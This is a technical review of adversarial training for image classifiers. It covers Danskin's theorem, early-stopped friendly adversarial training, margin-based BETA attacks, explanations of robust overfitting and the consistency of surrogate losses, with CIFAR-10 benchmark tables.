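For 15 updates, the objective stays at 0.744 while the classifier becomes steadily more robust. As it does, the search has to go further from the original example to find a point that is misclassified by a large enough margin. After the sixteenth update, the ball contains no such point, so the method switches to the point with the highest loss, and the objective starts to fall. A flat training loss therefore doesn't mean that this kind of training has stalled.

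The objective also does not determine which input to use. At the start, every point on the line from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.9) has a margin of -0.1 and a loss of 0.744. One update at (0.1, 0.3) raises the worst margin from -0.700 to -0.685, while one at (0.4, 0.9) raises it to -0.655, three times the improvement. Both points solve the inner problem equally well, so what the network learns depends on the path PGD happens to take, which the theorem does not cover.

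### What Danskin's theorem supports

Standard adversarial training also holds the attacked input fixed, but there the shortcut has better support. Danskin's theorem concerns the maximum of a function over a fixed, closed and bounded set, such as the perturbation ball. As Mądry and colleagues state it, the loss must be differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that changes continuously. If $\phi(\theta)$ is the highest loss in the ball, its rate of change when the weights move in direction $h$ is

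$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{x^* \in M(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta \, \ell(f_\theta(x^*), y)$$

where $M(\theta)$ contains all the points that reach the highest loss. If there is only one such point, the gradient of $\phi$ is simply the gradient of the loss at that point. A small enough step against it, if it is not zero, then lowers the highest loss in the ball.

Mądry and colleagues went further and claimed that this works at any maximiser, even when there are several. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The original proof shows that the highest loss rises in the direction of the gradient and concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. This inference holds for a smooth function but need not hold at a kink. Cevher (2023), a co-author of the counterexample, illustrates this with the absolute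 value in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data*. The function $|x|$ is the maximum of $x\delta$ over $\delta$ between -1 and 1, and it rises in both directions from $x = 0$.

A slightly larger example shows that the step can raise the highest loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose two points in the ball tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, -2). A step against the first gradient with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the first loss by $5\eta$ but raises the second by $3\eta$, so the highest loss goes up. This happens at any learning rate if the losses are linear in the weights. A step against the average gradient, (1, 0), would lower both losses by $\eta$.

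An exact tie may be rare, but a finite step can also raise the highest loss when the two losses are nearly tied. In this example, this happens if the second loss starts less than $3\eta$ below the first. Near-ties are plausible in practice, because Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with very similar losses around the same image.

Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it takes a finite set of adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the weighted combination of their gradients that best approximates the steepest descent. Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on CIFAR-10 using networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. They found that training was more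 stable than with PGD and that robustness rose faster early on. With batch normalisation and ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, PGD training still did better, and they say current theory cannot explain why. Cevher concludes in slides that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

The objection is therefore serious for the proof but, so far, minor for the method. Correcting the descent step would also leave open whether training converges. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) treats the attacker and the defender as players who take turns choosing their best response. It proves that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a game whose unique equilibrium is robust.

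### Approximate attacks and moving constraints

Danskin's theorem also requires the true maximum, which PGD may not find. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, but note that adversarial training still works well against the kind of perturbation used in training.

A poor inner solution can stop training altogether. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, give an example with a single weight $\theta$, a ReLU and squared loss:

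$$\min_\theta \; \max_{-1 \le x' \le 1} \; \max(\theta x', 0)^2$$

At $\theta = 1$, the loss is highest at $x' = 1$, where it equals 1 and its gradient with respect to the weight is 2. But the loss is flat at $x' = 0$, so an attack could stop there. The gradient with respect to the weight is zero at that point, so training on it would not change the weight.

Mądry and colleagues argue that if PGD finds a local maximum, the theorem applies to the smaller region where that point is the maximum, and the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. The same argument applies to an early-stopped attack in the linear example. PGD-4-0 returns (0.3, 0.7), which has the highest loss in a ball of radius 0.2, so the update is a valid step of standard adversarial training with half the usual epsilon.

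This support is weak, though, because the argument sets no lower limit on the size of the region. The argument also holds when the region contains only the clean input, so it would justify ordinary training just as well.

Early stopping faces a different obstacle when viewed as a minimisation. The version of Danskin's theorem for minima is less restrictive than the original when the set is fixed. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), a comparison of attacks on inputs with attacks on models, uses it to prove that a step against the gradient at *any* minimiser lowers the minimum, provided that the gradient is not zero. Ties are not a problem because lowering a minimum requires a lower loss at only one point, whereas lowering a maximum requires a lower loss at every tied point.

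The unconstrained min-min objective therefore has a sounder update rule than the min-max objective, even though it is useless for robustness. Friendly adversarial training loses this advantage because its constraint depends on the weights, which adds a second term to the correct derivative. In the flat region of the two-class case, that term exactly cancels the gradient that the algorithm uses.

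## Should the attacker and the defender optimise different losses?

In principle, the attacker and the defender should optimise different losses whenever there are more than two classes. Standard adversarial training uses one surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, for both the attack and the weight update, which makes it a zero-sum game. Robey and colleagues argue that the two players need different losses. The defender can safely minimise an upper bound on the error because its goal is to lower the error. The attacker's goal is to raise the error, and raising an upper bound need not do that.

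The practical benefit is less clear. On CIFAR-10, the corrected method has about the same robust accuracy as standard training at the best checkpoint, and higher accuracy only at the last one.

### How cross-entropy can mislead an attacker

Suppose there are ten classes and the perturbation ball contains two candidate inputs. At the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so it classifies the input correctly with a cross-entropy of 2.21. At the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so it misclassifies the input with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the correctly classified input and misses the adversarial example.

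The reason is easier to see if we write the loss in terms of score differences:

$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{z_k - z_y}\Big)$$

With two classes, the sum has only one term, $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, so the highest loss and the lowest margin occur at the same input and the problem disappears. With more classes, several wrong classes that are each slightly less probable than the correct one can together add more to the sum than a single wrong class that is more probable than the correct one.

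The same formula limits how far a cross-entropy attack can fall short, although Robey and colleagues do not derive this limit. With $K$ classes, the sum lies between $e^{-m}$ and $(K-1)e^{-m}$, so the margin at the highest-loss input exceeds the lowest margin in the ball by at most $\log(K-1)$. For ten classes, this is 2.20, so an exact attack on cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example only if no wrong class anywhere in the ball is more than nine times as probable as the correct one.

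Robey and colleagues also claim that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness, which is too strong. If the highest loss in the ball is below 0.69, the network makes no errors there, though with a highest loss of, for example, 1.5, it may or may not make one.

### The non-zero-sum objective

The proposed objective keeps cross-entropy for the defender and gives the attacker the margin. For each training input, the attacker picks a point in the ball where the margin is lowest:

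$$\tilde{x}_i \in \arg\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} m_\theta(x', y_i)$$

The defender then chooses the weights that make the average cross-entropy at these points as small as possible.

Proposition 1 of Robey and colleagues justifies having the attacker minimise the margin. If the lowest margin in the ball is negative, the input where it occurs is an adversarial example, and if it is positive, the ball contains none. Minimising the margin therefore solves the attacker's original problem, maximising the 0-1 loss, without approximation. It also gives the attack a gradient to follow, which the 0-1 loss does not. Finding the true minimum in a deep network is still hard, so this guarantee, like the min-max one, depends on the search succeeding.

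The margin has kinks where the strongest wrong class changes. The attack that Robey and colleagues propose, BETA (short for Best Targeted Attack), avoids them by running a separate search for each wrong class:

1. For each wrong class $j$, start at a random point in the ball.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps that raise $z_j - z_y$, and return to the ball after each.
3. Compare the end points and keep the one with the largest $z_j - z_y$.

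With ten classes this means nine searches, so ten-step BETA needs about 90 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for PGD-10.

A smoothed version trains on all nine end points and gives more weight to those with larger gaps. The smoothed attack objective is an upper bound on the original, because the log-sum-exp function it uses is never below the maximum it replaces. Robey and colleagues describe it as a lower bound, but the slip does not affect their algorithm, which still searches for each class separately.

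Using two losses also has a theoretical drawback. With more than two classes, BETA training chooses an input by its margin but lowers the cross-entropy at that input, so Danskin's theorem, which requires the attacker and the defender to optimise the same function, no longer applies.

### Three rules for choosing the training input

Robey and colleagues give an example of a linear classifier with three classes, whose scores are $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$. The input (0, -1) belongs to the first class and has scores (1, 0, 0). The ball is a disc of Euclidean radius 0.8. Robey and colleagues work out the inputs in the first and last rows below, and the middle row comes from applying the rule of friendly adversarial training to the same classifier.

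| Rule | Training input | Scores | Margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | (0, -0.20) | (0.20, 0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.970 |
| Lowest loss among misclassified points, $\rho = 0.1$ | (0.68, -0.58) | (0.58, -0.68, 0.68) | -0.10 | 0.870 |
| Lowest margin | (0.57, -0.43) | (0.43, -0.57, 0.57) | -0.13 | 0.920 |

The exact maximiser of cross-entropy is a correctly classified input, although the disc contains errors. (The shape of the ball matters. In a box of the same size, the highest loss would be at a corner that the classifier gets wrong.)

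The other two rules both find an error. If exact, each returns a misclassified input whenever the ball contains one, apart from errors smaller than $\rho$ in the case of friendly adversarial training. So they meet the same condition on the 0-1 loss:

$$\mathbb{1}\{x^* \text{ is misclassified}\} = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathbb{1}\{x' \text{ is misclassified}\}$$

The average rescaled loss over the chosen inputs therefore bounds the robust error, as in Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues. The highest loss also gives a valid bound, but training may then update the weights on a correctly classified input and leave an error elsewhere in the ball uncorrected.

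The argument for separate losses therefore supports training on a misclassified example, but it doesn't settle which one to use. The lowest-margin rule uses the worst one, while friendly adversarial training uses one of the mildest. With two classes, the lowest-margin rule is the standard min-max method, so the argument gives no reason to prefer milder examples.

Friendly adversarial training also meets the condition only in theory, because its early-stopped attack still tries to increase the cross-entropy. In the example above, PGD from the clean input moves straight from (0, -1) to (0, -0.20) without reaching a misclassified input, so stopping early changes nothing. Stopping early could help where PGD passes through a misclassified input on its way to a correctly classified one with a higher loss, because the attack would return the misclassified input instead of moving past it.

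### BETA on CIFAR-10

BETA works well as an attack. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points from AutoAttack's and ran about five times faster on average. But AutoAttack already includes a targeted attack, APGD-T, which matched BETA on one model and was slightly stronger on the other eight. The comparison is good evidence that targeted attacks in general are effective, but these were already in use.

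For training, Robey and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks at two checkpoints, the best one on held-out validation data and the last one. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best and the last checkpoint, in per cent:

| Training method | Clean | PGD-40 | 10-step BETA | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 / 83.21 | 45.91 / 39.45 | 43.64 / 40.21 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
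| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 / 81.42 | 47.76 / 42.92 | 44.31 / 40.97 | 43.34 / 41.33 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 / 77.20 | 48.41 / 41.55 | 44.81 / 41.22 | 45.00 / 42.90 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 / 86.67 | 43.94 / 42.56 | 42.62 / 42.61 | 41.44 / 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.22 / 45.00 | 44.54 / 44.36 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.20 / 48.70 | 46.91 / 45.90 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

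At the best checkpoint, PGD training and ten-step BETA training have nearly the same robust accuracy under APGD, at 44.36% and 44.32%, but BETA training's clean accuracy is 1.66 points higher. By the last checkpoint, BETA training's robust accuracy has barely changed, while PGD training's has fallen by 1.7 to 6.5 points, depending on the attack.

That range is suspicious, because the last PGD-trained checkpoint scores 39.45% against PGD-40 but 42.62% against APGD, which is supposed to be the stronger attack. Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the true figure is at most 39.45%, and APGD must have missed adversarial examples that PGD-40 found. The APGD column alone would make robust overfitting look mild here. If we take the lowest figure for each checkpoint, robust accuracy falls from 43.64% to 39.45% with PGD training and from 44.32% to 44.12% with ten-step BETA training,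 which is quite a large difference in robust overfitting.

This evidence has two gaps. Robey and colleagues used AutoAttack to check BETA as an attack, but do not report AutoAttack results for the networks trained with BETA. They also do not compare BETA with a PGD method that uses the same amount of computation, so the extra search, rather than the change of loss, might explain part of the result.

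### Reflecting the loss

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, made a similar argument for two classes. Their attacker maximises a reflected version of the logistic loss, which is a lower bound on the 0-1 loss:

$$\ell_-(m) = -\ell(-m) = -\log(1 + e^{m})$$

With two classes, the same input maximises both the logistic loss and its reflection, so an attacker that could find the exact maximum would gain nothing by using the reflection. But the reflection does change the gradient. An attack must change the network's output the most when the network is confidently right, and there the slope of the logistic loss is almost zero, while the slope of the reflected loss is close to -1.

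Their experiments on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST fit this explanation. Against an ordinarily trained network, PGD within a Euclidean ball caused errors on 0.3% of test images with the usual loss and 25.6% with the reflected one. The reflection made no difference for FGSM and its repeated version, which use only the sign of the gradient. So an attack can look harmless with the usual loss even when the maximum of that loss is in the right place.

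The reflected loss also allowed Mianjy and Arora to prove that the attack converges. For two-layer networks with a leaky ReLU activation, PGD finds a good attack whenever the ball contains an input that the network misclassifies by a sufficient margin. If a linear classifier can separate the data with a margin $\gamma$ larger than the attack radius $\nu$, adversarial training then reaches a small robust error, counting only such mistakes. The number of updates grows in proportion to $1/(\gamma - \nu)^2$. The assumption is very strong, because a linear classifier would be enough for such data.

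Strong attacks mattered less in training than in testing. Under the reflected Euclidean attack, networks trained with the weak version had an error of 3.4% and those trained with the reflected version 0.8%, compared with 25.6% for ordinary training. Mianjy and Arora conclude that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack, although they tested this only on an easy problem.

With more than two classes, their attack raises the score of the most probable wrong class. This can fail even for a linear classifier. Suppose the scores are $(2x_1, x_1, 10x_2)$ and the input is (1, 0), where the first class is correct and the second is the most probable wrong class. No change of size 0.3 lifts the second class's score above the first's, but moving to (1, 0.3) gives the third class a score of 3, while the first class scores 2. BETA would find this error because it tries every wrong class.

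On CIFAR-10, the reflection had almost no effect. With epsilon at 8/255 and 16 attack steps, robust accuracy was 48.92% with the usual loss and 48.79% with the reflected one. This suggests that the attacker's loss is not a major limitation there, at least when the attack considers only the closest rival.

### What causes robust overfitting?

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's use of cross-entropy as a surrogate for classification error, because the late fall in robust test accuracy almost disappears when they train with BETA. Other work makes this hard to accept as the main cause. Several methods prevent the fall while still attacking the cross-entropy, and robust overfitting also occurs in theoretical models with only two classes, where maximising the cross-entropy also maximises the classification error.

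In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) attribute robust overfitting to training examples with a low loss. At an epsilon of 8/255, removing these examples from training eliminated robust overfitting, while removing high-loss examples did not. Most of the harm came from examples whose loss had become low only after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attack has become too weak for these examples because the network is more robust.

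Their remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training, raises the loss of any example below a threshold, 1.5 on CIFAR-10. One version multiplies the low losses up to the threshold, which enlarges their gradients. The other perturbs the network's weights so that those examples become harder. Each cell gives the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 at the best and the last checkpoint, in per cent:

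| Method | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.29 / 44.43 | 47.99 / 42.08 |
| Loss scaling | 56.90 / 56.87 | 28.12 / 26.93 |
| Weight perturbation | 58.48 / 57.65 | 50.70 / 50.32 |

Weight perturbation nearly eliminates the fall without changing the attacker's loss, so preventing most of it does not require a corrected surrogate. Loss scaling also closes the gap between checkpoints, but PGD-20 then greatly overestimates the network's robustness. A small gap is therefore not evidence of robustness, which makes the missing AutoAttack results for BETA training more important.

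*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports a separate measurement that fits the pattern. The share of training images with a loss below 0.5 rose above 40% after the learning rate fell, but was only about 20% at the end of training with weight perturbation. This is weak evidence about the cause, since any network that overfits has low training losses.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss over training, then trained networks on subsets of 10,000 images. Robust test accuracy fell late in training for networks trained on a random subset, but not for those trained on the easiest images. For networks trained on the hardest images, it was close to chance throughout, and neither longer training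 nor other optimisers helped. When they trained on the full dataset, the loss on the hardest images fell fastest late in training, as the robust test error was rising.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures of loss. Yu and colleagues use an example's loss at the current point in training, while Liu and colleagues use its average over all epochs. An image that the network fits only after the learning rate falls can then have a low current loss but a high average loss. Such images could be the harmful ones in both sets of experiments, though neither group tested this.

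The accounts lead to different predictions about early-stopped attacks, which reduce the loss mainly on images that are easy to attack. If fitting hard examples causes the fall, milder attacks on them should help. Liu and colleagues note that instance adaptive training, which uses a smaller radius on hard images, reduces the fall. If low-loss examples cause the fall, milder attacks should not help and might do harm.

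More recent explanations focus on what the network learns from the difficult images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) points to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help the network rule out classes that lack them, but they also raise the score of any wrong class that has them. As training pushes the loss lower, the network stops relying on them. In a 200-epoch run, the paper's measure of shared features rose until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and was much lower by the end. Soft labels, which give some probability to other classes, preserved the shared features and reduced overfitting. Most of this evidence is correlational, but the explanation does account for why soft labels help.

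*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) identifies training images that a given architecture persistently fails to learn robustly. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks per architecture, using six methods and ten random seeds, and collected the images that all 60 misclassified under attack at their best checkpoints. They found 5,217 such images out of 50,000 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the larger WRN-34-10. They call these images "robustly unlearnable", but the images are unaltered, unlike the unlearnable examples made with min-min noise.

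Their theory covers adversarial distillation, in which a network learns from the output probabilities of a robust teacher. If the teacher is confident about images whose robust features the student cannot represent, the student memorises noise instead, and its robustness eventually falls. An uncertain teacher prevents this. The model has two classes and a logistic loss, so the loss is highest where the margin is lowest. Robust overfitting can therefore occur without the mismatch that Robey and colleagues describe.

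Researchers have not agreed on a single explanation for robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on subsets of training examples, training stability and the complexity of the functions a network must represent. A mismatched surrogate may still contribute when there are many classes. Training on only two CIFAR-10 classes would be a useful test, because the exact solutions of BETA and full PGD are then the same. If robust overfitting persisted, the surrogate mismatch could not be its cause in that setting.

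### Which surrogates are consistent under attack?

Robey and colleagues regard cross-entropy as a safe choice for the defender, but there are also theoretical reasons to doubt this. A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its average to its minimum also drives the classification error to its minimum. Calibration is a closely related condition on individual inputs, and is equivalent to consistency in ordinary classification. Cross-entropy satisfies both conditions there, but the results change once an attacker can alter the input.

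Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that no convex surrogate is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack if the data distribution can be arbitrary. Standard adversarial training minimises the highest value of a loss in the perturbation ball. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, proved that this objective is not calibrated either when the loss is convex and non-increasing, for both linear classifiers and one-layer ReLU networks.

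A small example shows how a convex loss can go wrong. Suppose an input has the label +1 half the time and -1 the other half. The best possible robust error is 50%, and any classifier that makes the same prediction throughout the ball achieves it. If the prediction changes within the ball, the attacker can always cause an error. The table gives the average highest loss in the ball, first for the ordinary logistic loss and then with a cap of log 2:

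| Scores in the ball | Robust error | Logistic loss | Capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 everywhere | 50% | 1.549 | 0.371 |
| 0.01 everywhere | 50% | 0.693 | 0.691 |
| From -0.01 to 0.01 | 100% | 0.698 | 0.693 |

The last classifier has twice the lowest possible error, yet its logistic loss is within 0.005 of the minimum, 0.693, and far below that of the confident classifier in the first row. This example has two classes, so replacing the attacker's loss with the margin would not help.

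The example depends on an input that is equally likely to have either label. Most CIFAR-10 images have a clear label, although Liu and colleagues found ambiguous and even mislabelled images among the hardest ones. The negative results concern what can happen for some distributions, and they don't show that cross-entropy is a poor choice on CIFAR-10.

Non-convex losses can avoid the problem by penalising scores close to the decision boundary, as Bao and colleagues recommend. For linear classifiers trained on noisy labels, Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, obtained better guarantees with a non-convex sigmoidal loss than with convex losses. For more than two classes, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) constructs smooth adversarial losses with guarantees for a specified set of classifiers. Earlier consistency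 results did not establish how quickly the error falls as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, according to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025).

The capped loss in the table is non-convex too, and it ranks the three classifiers sensibly. P-SAT's early-stopped attack maximises this loss in the two-class case, so the example gives some support to limiting the attack. It does not support the weight update, which uses the uncapped loss, or the exact objective of friendly adversarial training, which imposes no cap when the network misclassifies every point in the ball. The confident classifier in the first row does this whenever the label is -1.

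## What does early stopping gain, and what does it cost?

Early stopping reduces the computation needed for the training attack and raises clean accuracy by between half a point and three points, with little change in accuracy under PGD-20. The larger gains were measured against older published results. In an independent rerun with TRADES, clean accuracy rose by about half a point.

More robust networks tend to make more mistakes on unaltered images, which is called the accuracy-robustness trade-off. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness "can indeed be achieved without compromising the natural generalization". Taken literally, this is wrong, because their highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 89.94%, whereas a wide residual network trained on clean images reaches about 95%. The claim is plausible only in comparison with standard adversarial training.

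### The original results

Zhang and colleagues trained a WRN-32-10, a wide residual network, five times with friendly adversarial training and report the median accuracy after the last epoch. For the TRADES and MART versions, they used the slightly deeper WRN-34-10 and three runs. Every test used an epsilon of about 8/255, whatever the training epsilon. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Training method | Training epsilon | Clean | PGD-20 | Origin of the figures |
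|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 87.30 | 45.80 | Copied |
| Friendly adversarial training | 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | New |
| Friendly adversarial training | 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | New |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 8/255 | 88.64 | 49.14 | Copied |
| TRADES with early stopping, $\beta = 1$ | 8/255 | 89.94 | 49.70 | New |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 8/255 | 84.92 | 56.61 | Copied |
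| TRADES with early stopping, $\beta = 6$ | 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | New |
| TRADES with early stopping, $\beta = 6$ | 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | New |
| MART | 8/255 | 83.62 | 58.24 | Released network, retested |
| MART with early stopping | 8/255 | 86.40 | 57.89 | New |
| MART with early stopping | 16/255 | 84.39 | 59.13 | New |

At a training epsilon of 8/255, early stopping raises clean accuracy by 1.3 to 2.8 points and changes PGD-20 accuracy by less than one point in either direction. At 16/255, most of the gain in clean accuracy disappears, but PGD-20 accuracy rises by 4.06 points over standard training and by less than one point over TRADES and MART.

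Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the C&W attack that uses PGD steps with the margin in place of the cross-entropy. Under this attack, early stopping lowered MART's accuracy from 53.67% to 52.28%, four times the drop under PGD-20.

### How strong are the baselines?

Zhang and colleagues took the figures for standard training from Wang, Ma and colleagues' 2019 paper on dynamic adversarial training, and these figures match those that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. The TRADES figures come from the 2019 paper that introduced the method. In both cases, Zhang and colleagues used the test settings of the earlier paper but trained their own networks with a different schedule.

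Comparisons of FGSM accuracy between papers are unreliable unless the attacks start in the same way. In a retest of the released TRADES network, starting the attack from a random point raised accuracy from 61.06% to 67.00% under FGSM and from 56.61% to 57.18% under PGD-20.

The copied baseline for standard training is also far below what later researchers obtained. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2023) reports a rerun on a WRN-34-10 with 86.88% clean accuracy and 54.15% accuracy under PGD-20. The rerun is over eight points more robust than the copied result, at nearly the same clean accuracy, and 4.29 points more robust than friendly adversarial training with an epsilon of 16/255.

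The rerun selected the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test images, while Zhang and colleagues used the last epoch, so the difference does not show that standard training is better. Robust overfitting can account for a difference of this size. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, standard training lost almost eight points of PGD-20 accuracy between the best and the last checkpoint. That also makes the baseline too uncertain to support a claimed gain of 0.33 or even 4.06 points.

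The TRADES baseline is more reliable, since the same rerun gave 85.48% clean and 56.06% PGD-20 accuracy, close to the copied figures. Early-stopped TRADES has 1.12 points more clean accuracy than this rerun and almost identical PGD-20 accuracy, even though the choice of checkpoint favours the rerun.

### The tau sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 with every tau from 0 to 10 and a limit of 10 PGD steps. They repeated each run five times and tested the networks with FGSM, the C&W attack and PGD with 10, 20 and 100 steps. Tau = 10 is standard adversarial training, so the experiment compares it with early stopping under the same code and settings, which avoids the problem of copied baselines.

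As tau increased, clean accuracy fell throughout the range, while robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off at about 2. Beyond this point, a longer attack lowered clean accuracy without making the network measurably more robust, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 0 to 3. They acknowledge this trade-off and describe tau as a way to manage it.

The plateau is the paper's best evidence that full PGD goes further than necessary, but robust overfitting, a fall in robust accuracy late in training, might explain part of it. Training ran for 80 epochs, with a learning rate cut at epoch 60, so this fall had time to develop. If the fall is larger under full PGD, results from the last epoch would understate its advantage. Reporting the best checkpoint for each tau, chosen on separate validation images, would show whether overfitting contributes to the plateau.

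### A better curve or a move along it?

Every method with an adjustable strength can trade robustness for clean accuracy. In TRADES, lowering $\beta$ does this, and plotting robustness against clean accuracy for different values of $\beta$ gives a curve. Early stopping is useful only if it reaches a point above that curve, because otherwise a lower $\beta$ would achieve the same result.

In the copied results, lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 1 raises clean accuracy by 3.72 points and lowers PGD-20 accuracy by 7.47 points, a loss of about two points for each point gained. Early stopping at $\beta = 6$ raises clean accuracy by 1.68 points and lowers PGD-20 accuracy by 0.63 points. Linear interpolation between the TRADES results at $\beta = 6$ and $\beta = 1$ gives a loss of 3.37 points for the same gain.

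A defender could reach any point on this line by choosing one of the two networks at random for each input, so a new method should at least beat the line. Early stopping beats it by 2.7 points. However, a single network with an intermediate $\beta$ might also lie above the line, and the paper's large-network results do not include one.

In the 2023 reruns, which allow a closer comparison, early stopping with two extra steps gave TRADES on a ResNet-18 82.96% clean and 52.76% PGD-20 accuracy, compared with 82.41% and 52.68% without it. The gain in clean accuracy is real but small, and the PGD-20 difference is well within the standard errors of about 0.2. AutoAttack accuracy also differed little, at 49.83% with early stopping and 49.63% without it.

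The ARoW method from the same paper has results for several values of its penalty weight $\lambda$, so we can check early stopping against an actual curve:

| Method on ResNet-18 | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| ARoW, $\lambda = 5$ | 82.53 | 55.08 |
| ARoW, $\lambda = 4$ | 83.73 | 54.20 |
| ARoW, $\lambda = 3$ | 84.65 | 54.23 |
| ARoW, $\lambda = 2.5$ | 85.30 | 53.80 |
| ARoW with early stopping | 86.21 | 53.37 |

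Between $\lambda = 5$ and $\lambda = 2.5$, PGD-20 accuracy falls by 0.46 points for each point of clean accuracy gained. Extending this line to a clean accuracy of 86.21% gives a PGD-20 accuracy of 53.38%. The early-stopped network has 53.37%, so under PGD-20 early stopping looks the same as a further reduction in $\lambda$. It does better under AutoAttack, at about one point above the corresponding line. A straight extension may also overestimate plain ARoW's robustness, because robustness tends to fall faster as the penalty gets weaker.

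In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues compared several methods with TRADES and found friendly adversarial training more accurate on clean images but less robust overall. This is consistent with a move along the trade-off curve between clean accuracy and robustness. They also found that robust overfitting was less severe with friendly adversarial training.

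These results suggest that early stopping slightly improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, by perhaps one point of clean accuracy at equal robustness. Most of the difference between friendly and standard adversarial training in the original paper could come from the weak baseline and from a different balance between accuracy and robustness.

### Would a smaller epsilon do the same?

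The simplest way to make the training attack milder is to reduce epsilon. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had a clean accuracy of 82.26% at a training epsilon of 8/255, 85.13% at 6/255 and 88.30% at 4/255. Reducing epsilon from 8/255 to 6/255 raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points, about five times the gain from early stopping in the TRADES rerun.

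It is unclear how much early stopping reduces robustness. The paper labels its robust accuracies for these networks as tests at 8/255, but the attacks appear to be the same size as those used in training. For example, it lists 72.22% under PGD-20 for the network trained at 4/255. That figure is not credible for a full 8/255 attack, because the network trained at 8/255 reached only 68.50% against the much weaker 4/255 attack. Zhang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiments with different epsilons start at 0.03, just below 8/255, so they don't settle the question either.

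There is still reason to expect early stopping to be more efficient than a smaller epsilon. A smaller epsilon weakens the attack on every image, including those the network could learn to classify correctly throughout the full ball. Early stopping keeps the attack on those images at full strength and weakens it only where it has already caused an error.

### Savings in computation

Standard adversarial training with PGD-10 always uses ten backward passes per image for the attack. Friendly adversarial training stops the attack early, so it uses only as many passes as it needs to cause an error, plus tau. Zhang and colleagues counted these passes during 100 epochs of training on three networks, with tau from 0 to 3. Friendly adversarial training averaged far fewer than ten, and the average was lowest for small tau.

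Early stopping saves fewer passes as the network becomes more robust. For example, the average number of passes rose slightly at epochs 60 and 90, when a cut in the learning rate improved robustness.

Early stopping saves no computation on an image that withstands the whole attack. Suppose a ten-step attack runs in full on half the images and stops after four steps on average on the rest. The attack then needs an average of seven passes per image instead of ten. Including the pass for the weight update, the total falls from eleven to eight, a saving of 27%. To get this saving, the program has to remove finished images from the batch, since otherwise it keeps processing them until the last attack in the batch ends.

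### Training with a larger epsilon

Early stopping makes the biggest difference when epsilon is large. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with epsilons from 0.03 to 0.15 and tested them at 8/255. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy fell sharply above about 0.06 (roughly 15/255). Friendly adversarial training continued to work, although with a tau of 3 its performance dropped above 0.09. On SVHN, standard adversarial training already failed above 0.03.

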